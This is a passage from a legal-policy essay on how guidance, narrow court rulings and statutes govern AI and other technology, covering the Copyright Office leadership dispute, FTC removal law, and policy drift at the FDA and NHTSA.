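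- accountability: can voters remove the people who decided, directly or through someone they elected?

| Test | Guidance | Narrow ruling | Statute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Authority | Usually a broad statute, often an old one | The Constitution, once parties bring a dispute | The Constitution |
| Participation | The agency need not ask anyone | The parties, plus outsiders who file briefs | Elected members vote, and hearings are optional |
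| Reasons and review | Reasons are optional and courts often decline to review | Written reasons and an appeal, except when the Supreme Court refuses a case | No reasons needed, and courts ask only if it is constitutional |
| Accountability | Usually through the president | Federal judges serve for life | Voters can remove its authors |

Guidance is weakest on public participation and judicial review. An agency that skips public comment has no objections on record to answer, and if a court finds that the guidance isn't a final action, no judge reviews the agency's reasons. Agencies can still invite comments, as the Copyright Office did on AI, though only after it had started applying its policy. An applicant the Office refuses can also sue. The NSA's request for a pause in cryptography research gave outsiders no text to comment on or challenge.

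A narrow ruling is strong on authority because the judge uses only as much power as the dispute requires. It is weaker on participation because the parties choose the facts. In Thaler's case, neither side had much reason to argue for artists who shape their AI images. Judge Millett's narrow ruling partly makes up for this by leaving those artists' cases open.

### Who gets an open question back?

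Sunstein's 1996 essay also makes a democratic argument for minimalism. When judges leave a question open, elected officials can settle it, and some narrow rulings push the decision toward them. For example, the State Department refused a passport to the artist Rockwell Kent over alleged Communist ties. In *Kent v. Dulles* (1958), the Supreme Court avoided the constitutional question and held that Congress had not clearly given the department power to refuse passports for that reason, so officials who wanted the power had to ask Congress for it.

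*Kent* returned the question to Congress because it took power away from the officials who had been answering it. Many narrow rulings on technology leave the same people in charge. After Thaler lost, the Copyright Office kept judging how much human input copyright requires. After *Gonzalez*, platforms and lower courts kept working out what Section 230 protects. For years, unelected lawyers at Google helped decide whose location data the police could see.

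TikTok's history supports both Sunstein and this objection. After courts blocked Trump's 2020 restrictions on the app, Congress eventually passed a statute. The president then kept the app running despite the law. Taking power from officials doesn't guarantee that Congress will act, however. Congress has not restored the FTC's power to recover money, which the agency lost in *AMG*.

### How clearly must Congress speak?

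The Supreme Court enforces the authority test partly through the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency claiming extraordinary power to point to clear authorization from Congress. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the EPA had relied on the phrase "best system of emission reduction" in the Clean Air Act to push electricity generation from coal toward gas, wind and solar. Six justices held that Congress would have said so clearly if it had meant to give the agency a decision that large.

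The major questions doctrine is a serious obstacle to governing AI without new statutes, because that approach depends on finding power in old ones. If the FTC required a license to train large models, on the theory that training without one is an unfair practice, the rule would probably fail. The Copyright Office is safer, since the Copyright Act expressly requires it to refuse claims to material that copyright doesn't cover. Nobody has a precise test for which questions are major, though, and Justice Kagan has objected that the doctrine lets judges avoid applying a statute's text.

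Courts may give the executive branch more room on national security. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in 2025 that the Supreme Court had not applied the major questions doctrine to national security or foreign policy, which would help the government defend an order like the one that took two Claude models offline. But in February 2026 the Court rejected tariffs that Trump had imposed under an emergency-powers statute, and three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine.

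The nondelegation doctrine separately limits how much power Congress may give away, even when the statute is clear. *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025) was about a fund that subsidizes phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecommunications companies pay into it at a rate the FCC sets every quarter. The challengers argued that Congress had handed over its power to tax. Justice Kagan, writing for six justices, upheld the scheme under the long-standing test, which requires only an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency. The statute described the services the fund should support and required the FCC to raise an amount "sufficient" for them, which she read to mean no more and no less than they needed.

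Together, the two doctrines would let Congress give an agency broad power over AI if it did so in plain words, but they make it hard for an agency to claim such power by itself. Neither applies to advice, because an agency that only asks companies to cooperate claims no power and so needs no clear statute. The doctrines may therefore push officials toward the methods that allow the least participation and review.

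### Who can fire the Register of Copyrights?

The president appoints the Librarian of Congress with the Senate's consent, and the Librarian appoints the Register of Copyrights, currently Shira Perlmutter. Trump fired the Librarian on 8 May 2025. Perlmutter released her report on AI training the next day, and on 10 May the White House personnel office told her by email that her job was over, "effective immediately". Trump then named Todd Blanche, the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian, and Blanche named another Justice Department official to replace Perlmutter. She kept working, and said that, as far as she knew, nobody at the Library accepted Blanche as its head.

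Perlmutter also sued. A district judge refused to protect her job while the case went on, but on 10 September 2025 a D.C. Circuit panel voted two to one to order the administration not to interfere with her work. In *Perlmutter v. Blanche*, Judge Florence Pan reasoned that only the Librarian can remove the Register, and that Blanche was probably not lawfully the Librarian because the law on temporary appointments covers executive agencies and federal statutes repeatedly list the Library of Congress separately. Perlmutter alleges that Trump fired her because he disagreed with the report. Pan thought that punishing an adviser to Congress for her advice was "akin to the President trying to fire a federal judge's law clerk".

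Judge Justin Walker dissented. He considered the Register's work executive, wherever the Office sits, because the Register oversees the examination of applications, issues registrations and writes regulations. He relied on recent Supreme Court orders under which the government generally suffers more from keeping an official it has fired than the official suffers from temporarily losing the post. He did not argue that the firing was lawful.

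The judges were describing different parts of the same job. The training report was non-binding advice to Congress. Refusing to register Jason Allen's picture applied a federal statute to a member of the public, much as other agencies do. Political control is easier to justify for such decisions and does more damage to advice. Courts give weight to an agency's opinion because of its reasoning, and a judge has less cause to trust a report if its author could lose her job for reaching a politically unwelcome conclusion.

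The Solicitor General's *Application to Stay the Interlocutory Injunction* (2025) asked the Supreme Court that October to lift the order, calling it improper interference with the president's power over executive officers. Perlmutter replied, SCOTUSblog reports, that a president could then get around Congress by firing a senior official and using the vacancy to take over that official's appointments. The justices waited until they had decided two other removal cases, then turned the government down on 30 June 2026. Their unsigned two-sentence order was "not a ruling on the merits", as quoted in IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Trump’s Bid to Oust Perlmutter for Now* (2026). Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) notes that the order leaves open whether Trump can remove officials within the Library.

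In *Slaughter, Cook, and Perlmutter*, the law professor Blake Reid (2026) suspects that the justices avoided the case because both ways of deciding it looked bad. They could have taken away the Office's executive functions, which might have wrecked the registration system, or made an exception to the rule on removal that they had announced the day before. Reid also points out that Trump has always had a lawful way to replace Perlmutter, because a new Librarian confirmed by the Senate could dismiss her at once. Elected officials already control the Office, and the lawsuit is mainly about whether the president can control it without the Senate.

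The order kept Perlmutter in place without settling her case. Lowenstein Sandler's *SCOTUS Ruling Re-Opens the Door on the Copyright Office’s AI Training Report* suggests that the Office could now formally publish the report, which would help copyright owners suing developers. At the D.C. Circuit, Perlmutter filed a brief on 31 August relying on the Supreme Court's decision protecting a Federal Reserve governor (Robertson, 2026, *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*). The administration answered that the decision doesn't entitle her to stay (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*). The D.C. Circuit does not appear to have ruled by early December.

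### A bill to make the Register a presidential appointee

Congress could end the dispute by rewriting the statute, and the House has voted to do so. Under H.R. 6028, the *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act*, the president would appoint the Register with the Senate's consent. The senior members of both parties on four committees would first recommend three people whom the president "may consider", so he could apparently choose someone else. The Register would no longer need the Librarian's approval for regulations. The Librarian would become a congressional appointee, whom House and Senate leaders could remove at any time by majority vote.

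The bill would make it clearer who is responsible for the Office's decisions on AI, but it would also give more power to one official chosen by the president. Bloomberg Government's *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch* (2026) describes the bill as a step toward letting the president fire the Register as well. Both parties backed it in the House, where Joe Morelle, the top Democrat on the Committee on House Administration, spoke in its favor, according to the committee Democrats' *House Passes Legislative Branch Improvements Legislation* (2026).

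The digital rights group EFF wants the Senate to reject the bill. It predicts that every administration will look for a Register who shares its views and that copyright industries will spend more on lobbying over the choice. It also objects that Congress held no hearings. This complaint is fair, and it shows that elected bodies do not always consult more widely than unelected ones. The House allowed 40 minutes of debate on 8 June 2026 and passed the bill by voice vote, whereas the Copyright Office had spent more than a year on public comments before it reported on AI authorship.

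The Senate received the bill the next day and had taken no further action by early September, according to LegiScan's *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act*. No vote appears to have followed. The bill will expire when this Congress ends unless the Senate passes it within weeks.

### The FTC under the president

The Supreme Court has already settled a similar dispute over the FTC. The agency's 1914 statute let a president fire commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Trump dismissed two Democratic commissioners, including Rebecca Slaughter, whom he had not accused of any of these. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, decided on 29 June 2026, six justices held the restriction unconstitutional and overruled a 1935 precedent that had upheld it. The same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court kept the protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the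 central bank's unusual history.

Chief Justice Roberts's reasoning in *Slaughter* is the best reply to the charge that agency government is undemocratic. People who carry out federal law answer to the president, who answers to voters. If one person is responsible, Roberts wrote, the people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that agencies outside the president's control are still subject to politics, since they tend to become more obedient to Congress. For that point he cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, who was then a law professor and later joined the dissent in *Slaughter*.

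A voter who objects to the FTC's policy on chatbots or to the canceled Rytr order can now hold the president responsible. Under the old statute, a president could inherit commissioners who disagreed with him and have no way to remove them.

Justice Sotomayor disputes the democratic argument in her dissent. She argues that Congress and more than a dozen presidents set up agencies like the FTC so that some decisions would also depend on "judgment, expertise, and the public good", and that unelected justices have now overridden elected officials' choice to make those agencies independent. *Slaughter* was not a narrow ruling, although it left some questions open, such as whether Congress can protect Tax Court judges from removal. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told the ABA Journal that some of its language is "exceptionally broad" and could weaken protection for ordinary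 federal workers, who write most guidance.

Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but worried that the ruling leaves the president in control of the FTC's powers to write rules, prosecute and judge cases in-house. Gorsuch wrote that "while electoral accountability is a good thing, it cannot be the only thing". He also noted that Congress can hand over power by a simple majority but may need two thirds of each chamber to get it back, because a president who wants to keep it can veto its return. He would have courts apply the major questions and nondelegation doctrines more strictly, which would shrink the agency powers on which most binding federal AI policy rests.

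### When a new president withdraws the guidance

The Trump administration quickly withdrew guidance that its predecessor had issued on AI and consumers. In January 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission took down documents explaining how civil rights law applies to hiring software. That May the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents, some of them from 2011. One, less than seven months old, had advised employers that the Fair Credit Reporting Act can cover algorithmic scores they buy about workers, which would require them to get a worker's consent and let the worker dispute mistakes.

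Neither agency had to take comments first. The statutes stayed the same, so a worker can still sue over a biased hiring tool or an inaccurate score. The people who lost most were probably those without lawyers, such as small employers trying to follow the law and applicants who didn't know they had a claim.

The withdrawals are fairly accountable to voters. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's executive order on AI, and its candidate won. But hardly anyone chose a president because of a circular on workers' scores. A presidential election settles a few large questions and gives the winner control over thousands of small ones. Voters also can't hold Trump accountable at the next election, because he can't run again. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, but the agencies will answer to Trump until January 2029.

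Courts can sometimes make an agency explain why it withdrew a policy. In 2020 the Supreme Court set aside the first Trump administration's decision to end a program that protected immigrants who had arrived as children, because officials had not properly considered how much people had come to rely on it. A 2012 memorandum had created the program. That precedent would be little help to workers who want the hiring guidance back, because the guidance only explained rights they already had. A copyright applicant might have a stronger case if a new Register abandoned the rules on disclaiming AI material, since thousands of registrations depend on them.

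### Standards from a private consortium

Voters can influence agencies by electing the president, but this gives them less influence over standards that private groups draft. One example is NHTSA's research consortium with an affiliate of the engineering society SAE. Safety advocates don't want the consortium's work to replace binding federal rules on driverless cars.

The arrangement passes the authority test. A 1995 statute directs agencies to use technical standards from private bodies where practical, and *Consumers' Research* supports a private role as long as the agency makes the decisions. In that case, Justice Kagan found it lawful for a private company to calculate the figures for the phone subsidy fund because the FCC has the final say. Engineers from car companies also know things that NHTSA's shrinking staff may not.

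The difficulty is that a company can send engineers to meetings for three years, while a group representing pedestrians or crash victims may struggle to send anyone. Notice and comment would correct some of this imbalance if NHTSA proposed the consortium's work as a binding standard, but the advocates worry about what happens if it doesn't.

Private standards can gain influence anyway. SAE devised the numbered levels of driving automation, and NHTSA used "Level 2" in its order on which crashes companies must report. The Eno Center for Transportation expects the consortium's standards to influence industry practice and state and federal regulation, although it thinks Congress would have to act before they could override state law. They could also affect lawsuits, because juries often hear evidence of industry standards when deciding whether a product was reasonably safe. A carmaker sued over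 a crash might then defend itself with a standard that it helped write and that NHTSA never opened to public comment.

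## Does it keep up with the technology or go out of date?

Guidance is easier to revise than a statute, so it should keep up with AI better, but only if someone has a reason to revise it. NHTSA published its technical guidance on driverless cars in 2017 and was still working on an update in August 2026.

Political scientists call this kind of aging "drift." *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004) used the word for changes in a policy's effect without significant changes in its structure. Hacker studied American social programs since the 1970s. Congress had cut few of them deeply, but they covered a shrinking share of the risks families faced. Hacker argued that much of this was deliberate. In the early 1990s, for example, reformers tried to extend health coverage because private insurance was covering fewer people. Conservatives and affected businesses defeated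 them, and government protection shrank relative to need without anyone repealing a program.

People who want little regulation of AI can similarly get it without proposing a repeal. If AI systems take on tasks that no agency supervises, existing law covers less of the risk each year. The senators who stopped AI safety bills in September 2026 got that result, whatever their motives.

A policy can also fail because an agency reverses itself so often that nobody can plan around its decisions, or because the agency neglects a temporary policy until it becomes permanent.

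### Frozen numbers and frozen categories

*Litigating Policy Drift* (2023) distinguishes drift that comes from a fixed number from drift that comes from a fixed category. The federal minimum wage is an example of the first. It reached $7.25 in 2009, and by 2022 inflation had cut its value by 27.4%. Unemployment insurance is an example of the second, because it covers employees and not independent contractors. As more people took up work such as driving for ride-share companies, the same rule protected a smaller share of workers.

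California's SB 53 sets a fixed threshold for training computation, so it will miss dangerous models if developers learn to build them with less computation. Federal vehicle standards assume a human driver, and copyright law assumes a human author.

Galvin and Hacker (2020) conclude in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift* that drift is most likely when parties are polarized, when many people can block a change, and when a policy has weak provisions for updating itself. Nobody can do much about the first two in Congress, so the practical question is how to write policies with stronger provisions for updating.

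Officials can counter drift through conversion, which means reinterpreting an existing rule to serve new purposes. NHTSA attempted this in its 2016 letter to Google, which treated software as the driver. But an agency that can reinterpret a rule once can do so again, which is how frequent reversals happen.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has recently reversed itself on software that advises doctors, some of which Congress removed from its control in 2016. Guidance the FDA issued in 2022 said a program had to offer more than one recommendation to be exempt from its oversight. In January 2026 the FDA decided that a program offering a single recommendation could qualify too, according to Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), which calls this a significant departure. The dispute was over how to read one of the statute's criteria, so improvements in medical software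 since 2022 don't obviously explain the change. Any developer that had added a second recommendation just to satisfy the 2022 guidance had done unnecessary work.

### A draft that lasted 16 years

The FDA's earlier software policy is the best-known case of a temporary policy that outlived its usefulness. In 1989 the agency drafted a general policy, known as the Draft Software Policy, on how it would decide whether a computer product was a medical device and how it would regulate those that were. It never finished the draft, and medical software then multiplied and became much more complex. The FDA's *Policy for Device Software Functions and Mobile Medical Applications* (2022) explains that the agency withdrew the draft in 2005 because it no longer adequately covered all the issues.

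The FDA has not issued an overarching software policy since it withdrew its 1989 draft, although it has classified particular kinds of program. According to *New FDA Draft Guidance Sheds Light On Regulation of 'Mobile Medical Apps'* in BNA Medical Devices Law & Industry Report, the agency erased the draft from its website and left companies "somewhat in the dark" about when software counted as a device. It proposed guidance on mobile apps in 2011 and finished it in 2013, eight years after the withdrawal.

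In *Regulating Disruptive Innovation*, the law professor Cortez (2014) used this history to answer Tim Wu, another law professor. Wu had argued that agencies facing a disruptive technology should avoid formal rules and rely on what he called threats, such as guidance and warning letters, because threats are more flexible and make an agency less likely to regulate too early or in the wrong way. Cortez replied that threats can "calcify" into weak defaults. Once officials and companies get used to them, it often takes a tragedy or another large failure to revive interest in regulation. He advised agencies to use threats briefly, as a step toward binding action. If they fear making a mistake, they can write binding rules and experiment with the timing or the means of enforcement.

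Cortez's contrasting example was the FCC, which began with threats to internet providers and soon followed them with binding rules and enforcement. This avoided neglect, but the FCC's policy has since been reversed repeatedly. In 2015 the FCC adopted strict rules requiring providers to treat all internet traffic equally. It repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, and in January 2025 an appeals court struck them down, relying on *Loper Bright*.

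The FDA's experience is still good evidence that an agency can forget a provisional policy, but it doesn't show that a binding rule would have worked better. A binding rule on medical software written in 1989 might also have become obsolete, and the FDA would have needed notice and comment to repeal it.

### Prompts, as of January 2025

The Copyright Office tried to prevent this problem by tying its conclusion about prompts to the technology of January 2025. Sidley's *Commercial Litigation and Disputes Update* (2025) reports that the Office found AI models followed instructions inconsistently and filled in whatever the prompt left out. The Office illustrated this with a very descriptive prompt for a picture of a cat. According to The TMCA's *Generative AI and the Copyright Office*, the picture lacked the "highly detailed wood" the prompt asked for. The software also supplied details the prompt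 hadn't specified: the cat's breed, the clothes under its robe and its human hands.

The Copyright Office said its conclusion could change. "There may come a time when prompts can sufficiently control expressive elements," it wrote, and "a different conclusion may be called for" if new technology gave users more control, according to Law360's *AI Art Needs Human Input For Copyrights, Gov't Report Says*.

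Some of that technology has arrived, in the step-by-step image models that the government mentioned in Jason Allen's case. Someone who dislikes the cat's chair can ask for a wooden one and keep most of the picture. This weakens the Office's point that the software ignores some instructions. Its point that the software fills gaps in the instructions is stronger, because a user who asks for a wooden chair still gets one that the software designed.

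The Office's reasoning has also become less likely to go out of date. Frankfurt Kurnit's *Key Insights on Copyright and AI* notes that the Office denied protection to the images in *Zarya of the Dawn* in 2023, stressing that Midjourney responded to prompts in an "unpredictable way". By 2025 the Office was asking mainly how much control the user had. Better software won't automatically overturn this newer reasoning, because even a perfectly predictable generator could make most of the creative choices itself.

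The Copyright Office protects creative edits but not prompts, a distinction that is hard to apply to newer tools because their users edit by writing prompts. When someone types "move the lamp to the left and make it brass", an examiner has to decide whether that is an instruction to a machine or an edit by an author, and the Office's general conclusion about prompts doesn't settle it.

In January 2025 the Office said it would supplement its 2023 registration guidance and update the relevant parts of the Compendium, according to IPWatchdog's *Part Two* (2025). Sixteen months later it was still promising more guidance, and the 2021 edition of the Compendium was still current. So the Office described the facts that would change its mind, but it didn't make anyone responsible for checking for them or set a date for doing so. Allen's lawsuit can't provide that check either, because it concerns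 a picture he made with the 2022 version of Midjourney.

### Old advice and a fresh order

When NHTSA wrote its 2017 guidance on automated driving, no company was carrying paying passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Transportation Secretary Duffy announced an update in March 2026, and the department was still promising it in September. According to *The On-Ramp*, a newsletter from the law firm Venable, the update is to cover safety cases, safety management systems and remote operations.

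NHTSA has amended its crash-reporting order three times since 2021. Companies have to obey the order, so they complained about the parts they found wasteful, such as duplicate reports. Agency staff read the reports every week and could see what was missing or useless. Federal law also limits approval for this kind of compulsory data collection to three years at a time, so in March 2026 the agency had to ask the White House budget office for an extension and invite public comment on the order.

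Nothing comparable happened with the guidance. A company that thought the 2017 advice was out of date could ignore it, and had little reason to spend money trying to change it. The comparison is a little unfair because revising a reporting form is easier than agreeing on how to design a safe driving system, but nine years is a long time even for the harder task.

### Binding rules drift too

The federal vehicle standards are binding, and they have gone out of date because their drafters, many of them working decades ago, reasonably assumed a human driver. NHTSA's 2026 proposals would leave in place some requirements based on that assumption. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* cites rearview mirrors, backup cameras, illuminated indicators and hand-operated controls.

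Updating such standards one at a time is slow. In 2022 NHTSA amended 13 crash-protection standards, which took more than 15,000 words of new regulatory text. It also commissioned a four-volume study from the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute on adapting the standards, and the last volume came out in December 2025. For the wiper and defroster standards, NHTSA proposed a much simpler change, a sentence exempting vehicles without manual controls. The SELF DRIVE Act would exempt driverless vehicles from such equipment requirements in every standard at once.

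As cars have changed, the standards have become both too strict and too lax. They forbid a car without a foot brake, which nobody in the 1960s was trying to forbid. They also cover less of what makes a car dangerous, because when software does the driving, they regulate the brakes but not the system that controls them. The 2026 proposals deal with the first problem, but the second has to wait for the driving standard.

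An outdated binding rule also costs more than outdated advice, because a company like Zoox can't ignore it and has to get an exemption.

### What keeps a rule current

Five features help an instrument stay up to date: terms the agency can revise, compulsory data, an expiry date, a scheduled review, and a duty to answer petitions for change.

| Instrument | What helps keep it current | What it lacks |
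| --- | --- | --- |
| Copyright Office guidance on AI | The Office can revise it at any time, and applicants must disclose AI material | An expiry date or scheduled review |
| NHTSA's 2017 guidance | Since May 2026, the department should answer petitions to withdraw guidance within 90 days | Compulsory data, an expiry date or scheduled review |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Compulsory data, and an approval that lapses after at most three years | Mileage figures to compare the crashes with |
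| Zoox's exemption | Operating conditions that NHTSA can revise, and an end date of 31 July 2028 | Public comment on the revisions |
| Federal vehicle standards | By statute, NHTSA has 120 days to grant or deny a petition for a change | An expiry date, or a quick way to make the change |
| FTC consent orders | Reports from the company, and an end date, often after 20 years | A scheduled review before then |
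| California's SB 53 | Incident reports, and yearly advice from a state department on updating its definitions | A way to update them without the legislature |

An expiry date is the strongest of these devices, but it can do harm. Zoox will lose its exemption in July 2028 unless NHTSA renews it, so the company has a strong reason to return with evidence of how its vehicles have performed. But a consumer protection with an expiry date could lapse through neglect, because the people who benefit may not know it exists and so may not ask for a renewal.

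Terms that an agency can revise suit software especially well because developers keep changing it, but here too the FDA needed help from Congress. Cortez's *Digital Health and Regulatory Experimentation at the FDA* describes the agency's plans to check digital health products more after they go on sale than before, and to judge companies instead of individual products. In 2022 the FDA finished a pilot program for judging companies and concluded that the approach would need new legislation. That December, Congress passed a narrower reform that lets a manufacturer get approval for planned changes to a device along with the device itself. NHTSA obtained a similar power over driverless cars by reinterpreting its exemption statute, which was quicker but leaves more room for a lawsuit.

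Agencies tend to review their rules only occasionally. In January 2026 NHTSA opened a two-month comment period asking the public which of its standards were "vestigial", meaning they add cost without improving safety, particularly where they concern outdated technology. A request like this can lead an agency to remove old rules, but it doesn't oblige the agency to repeat the review.

An agency can also make neglect easier to see by keeping a public list of the guidance it has withdrawn. FDA's *Withdrawn or Expired Guidance* includes an enforcement policy on X-ray equipment that the agency issued in October 1993 and withdrew on 6 March 2026. Taking 32 years to withdraw a policy is a poor record, but manufacturers can at least see from the list that it no longer applies. In 2005, by contrast, the FDA simply deleted its software draft.

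### Do courts correct drift?

*Litigating Policy Drift* explains why courts seldom correct drift. Judges don't think it is their job to update laws. A person harmed by slow change may not know which old policy caused the harm, and has trouble establishing standing. Lawmakers can also defend themselves by saying they did nothing.

The article's main example concerns sales tax. In *Quill v. North Dakota* (1992), the Supreme Court held that a state could not make a company collect its sales tax unless the company had a physical presence there. As online shopping grew, states lost a great deal of revenue. The Court abandoned the rule in *South Dakota v. Wayfair* (2018). Most states with a sales tax then set fixed thresholds, typically $100,000 in sales or 200 transactions. These also began to go out of date. As online trade grew, the transaction limit caught more small sellers, and South Dakota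 repealed its transaction limit in 2023.

The justices corrected their own reading of the Constitution in *Wayfair*, and did the same for phone records in *Carpenter*. Judges are much less willing to update a statute, as Thaler found.

*Loper Bright* has probably made it harder for the law to keep up with technology. The justices wrote that "every statute's meaning is fixed at the time of enactment". Before that decision, an agency could sometimes adopt a new reading of an unclear statute even after a court had accepted a different one. Now a court's reading generally stands until Congress or a higher court changes it. Agencies can still revise their positions on whatever a court leaves open, which is a good reason for judges to rule narrowly. Millett's ruling lets the Copyright Office reconsider its view of prompts as the tools improve, but a narrow ruling can't make it do so.

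A petition can sometimes give a court a suitable case. In 1999 environmental groups and others asked the EPA to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars under the Clean Air Act, and in 2003 it refused. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court held that the Act's broad definition of an air pollutant covered these gases and that the agency had to justify its refusal by the terms of the statute. A safety group could similarly petition NHTSA for a standard on driving software. However, the greenhouse gas case took more than seven years, and courts defer heavily to an agency's refusal to write a rule.

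The broad wording of the Clean Air Act mattered as much as the petition. Congress had not listed every pollutant, so the law could cover one that few people worried about when it passed. Section 5 of the FTC Act is useful against AI companies for the same reason. Broad wording can still apply as technology changes, but it gives companies little notice of what they must do, as Wyndham complained.

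### The case for an old, clear rule

In *Quill* the justices defended their rule partly by arguing that a clear rule reduces litigation and "encourages settled expectations", which encourages companies to invest. People can plan around a rule that fits badly if they know it will last. *Litigating Policy Drift* adds that there is no neutral way to judge whether a rule needs updating, since a rule that seems outdated to some people seems stable to others.

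This argument is persuasive for copyright in AI images. If the Office re-examined its finding with every new generator, whether an artist owned a picture would depend on which version of which program they had used and when. A judge hearing an infringement case ten years later would have to work out how a discontinued model had responded to a particular prompt. A flat rule that prompts never count would be unfair to some artists who control their images closely, but everyone would know in advance how it applied to them. A novelist choosing between an AI cover and a human illustrator would probably find that more useful than a more accurate rule that kept changing.

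The argument that leaving old standards alone protects settled expectations is weaker for driverless cars. Zoox could plan around the clear requirement of a foot brake, but no old rule covers driving software. Leaving the standards alone there protects the expectations of companies that would rather not have a standard, but not those of other road users, who were used to every driver having passed a state test.
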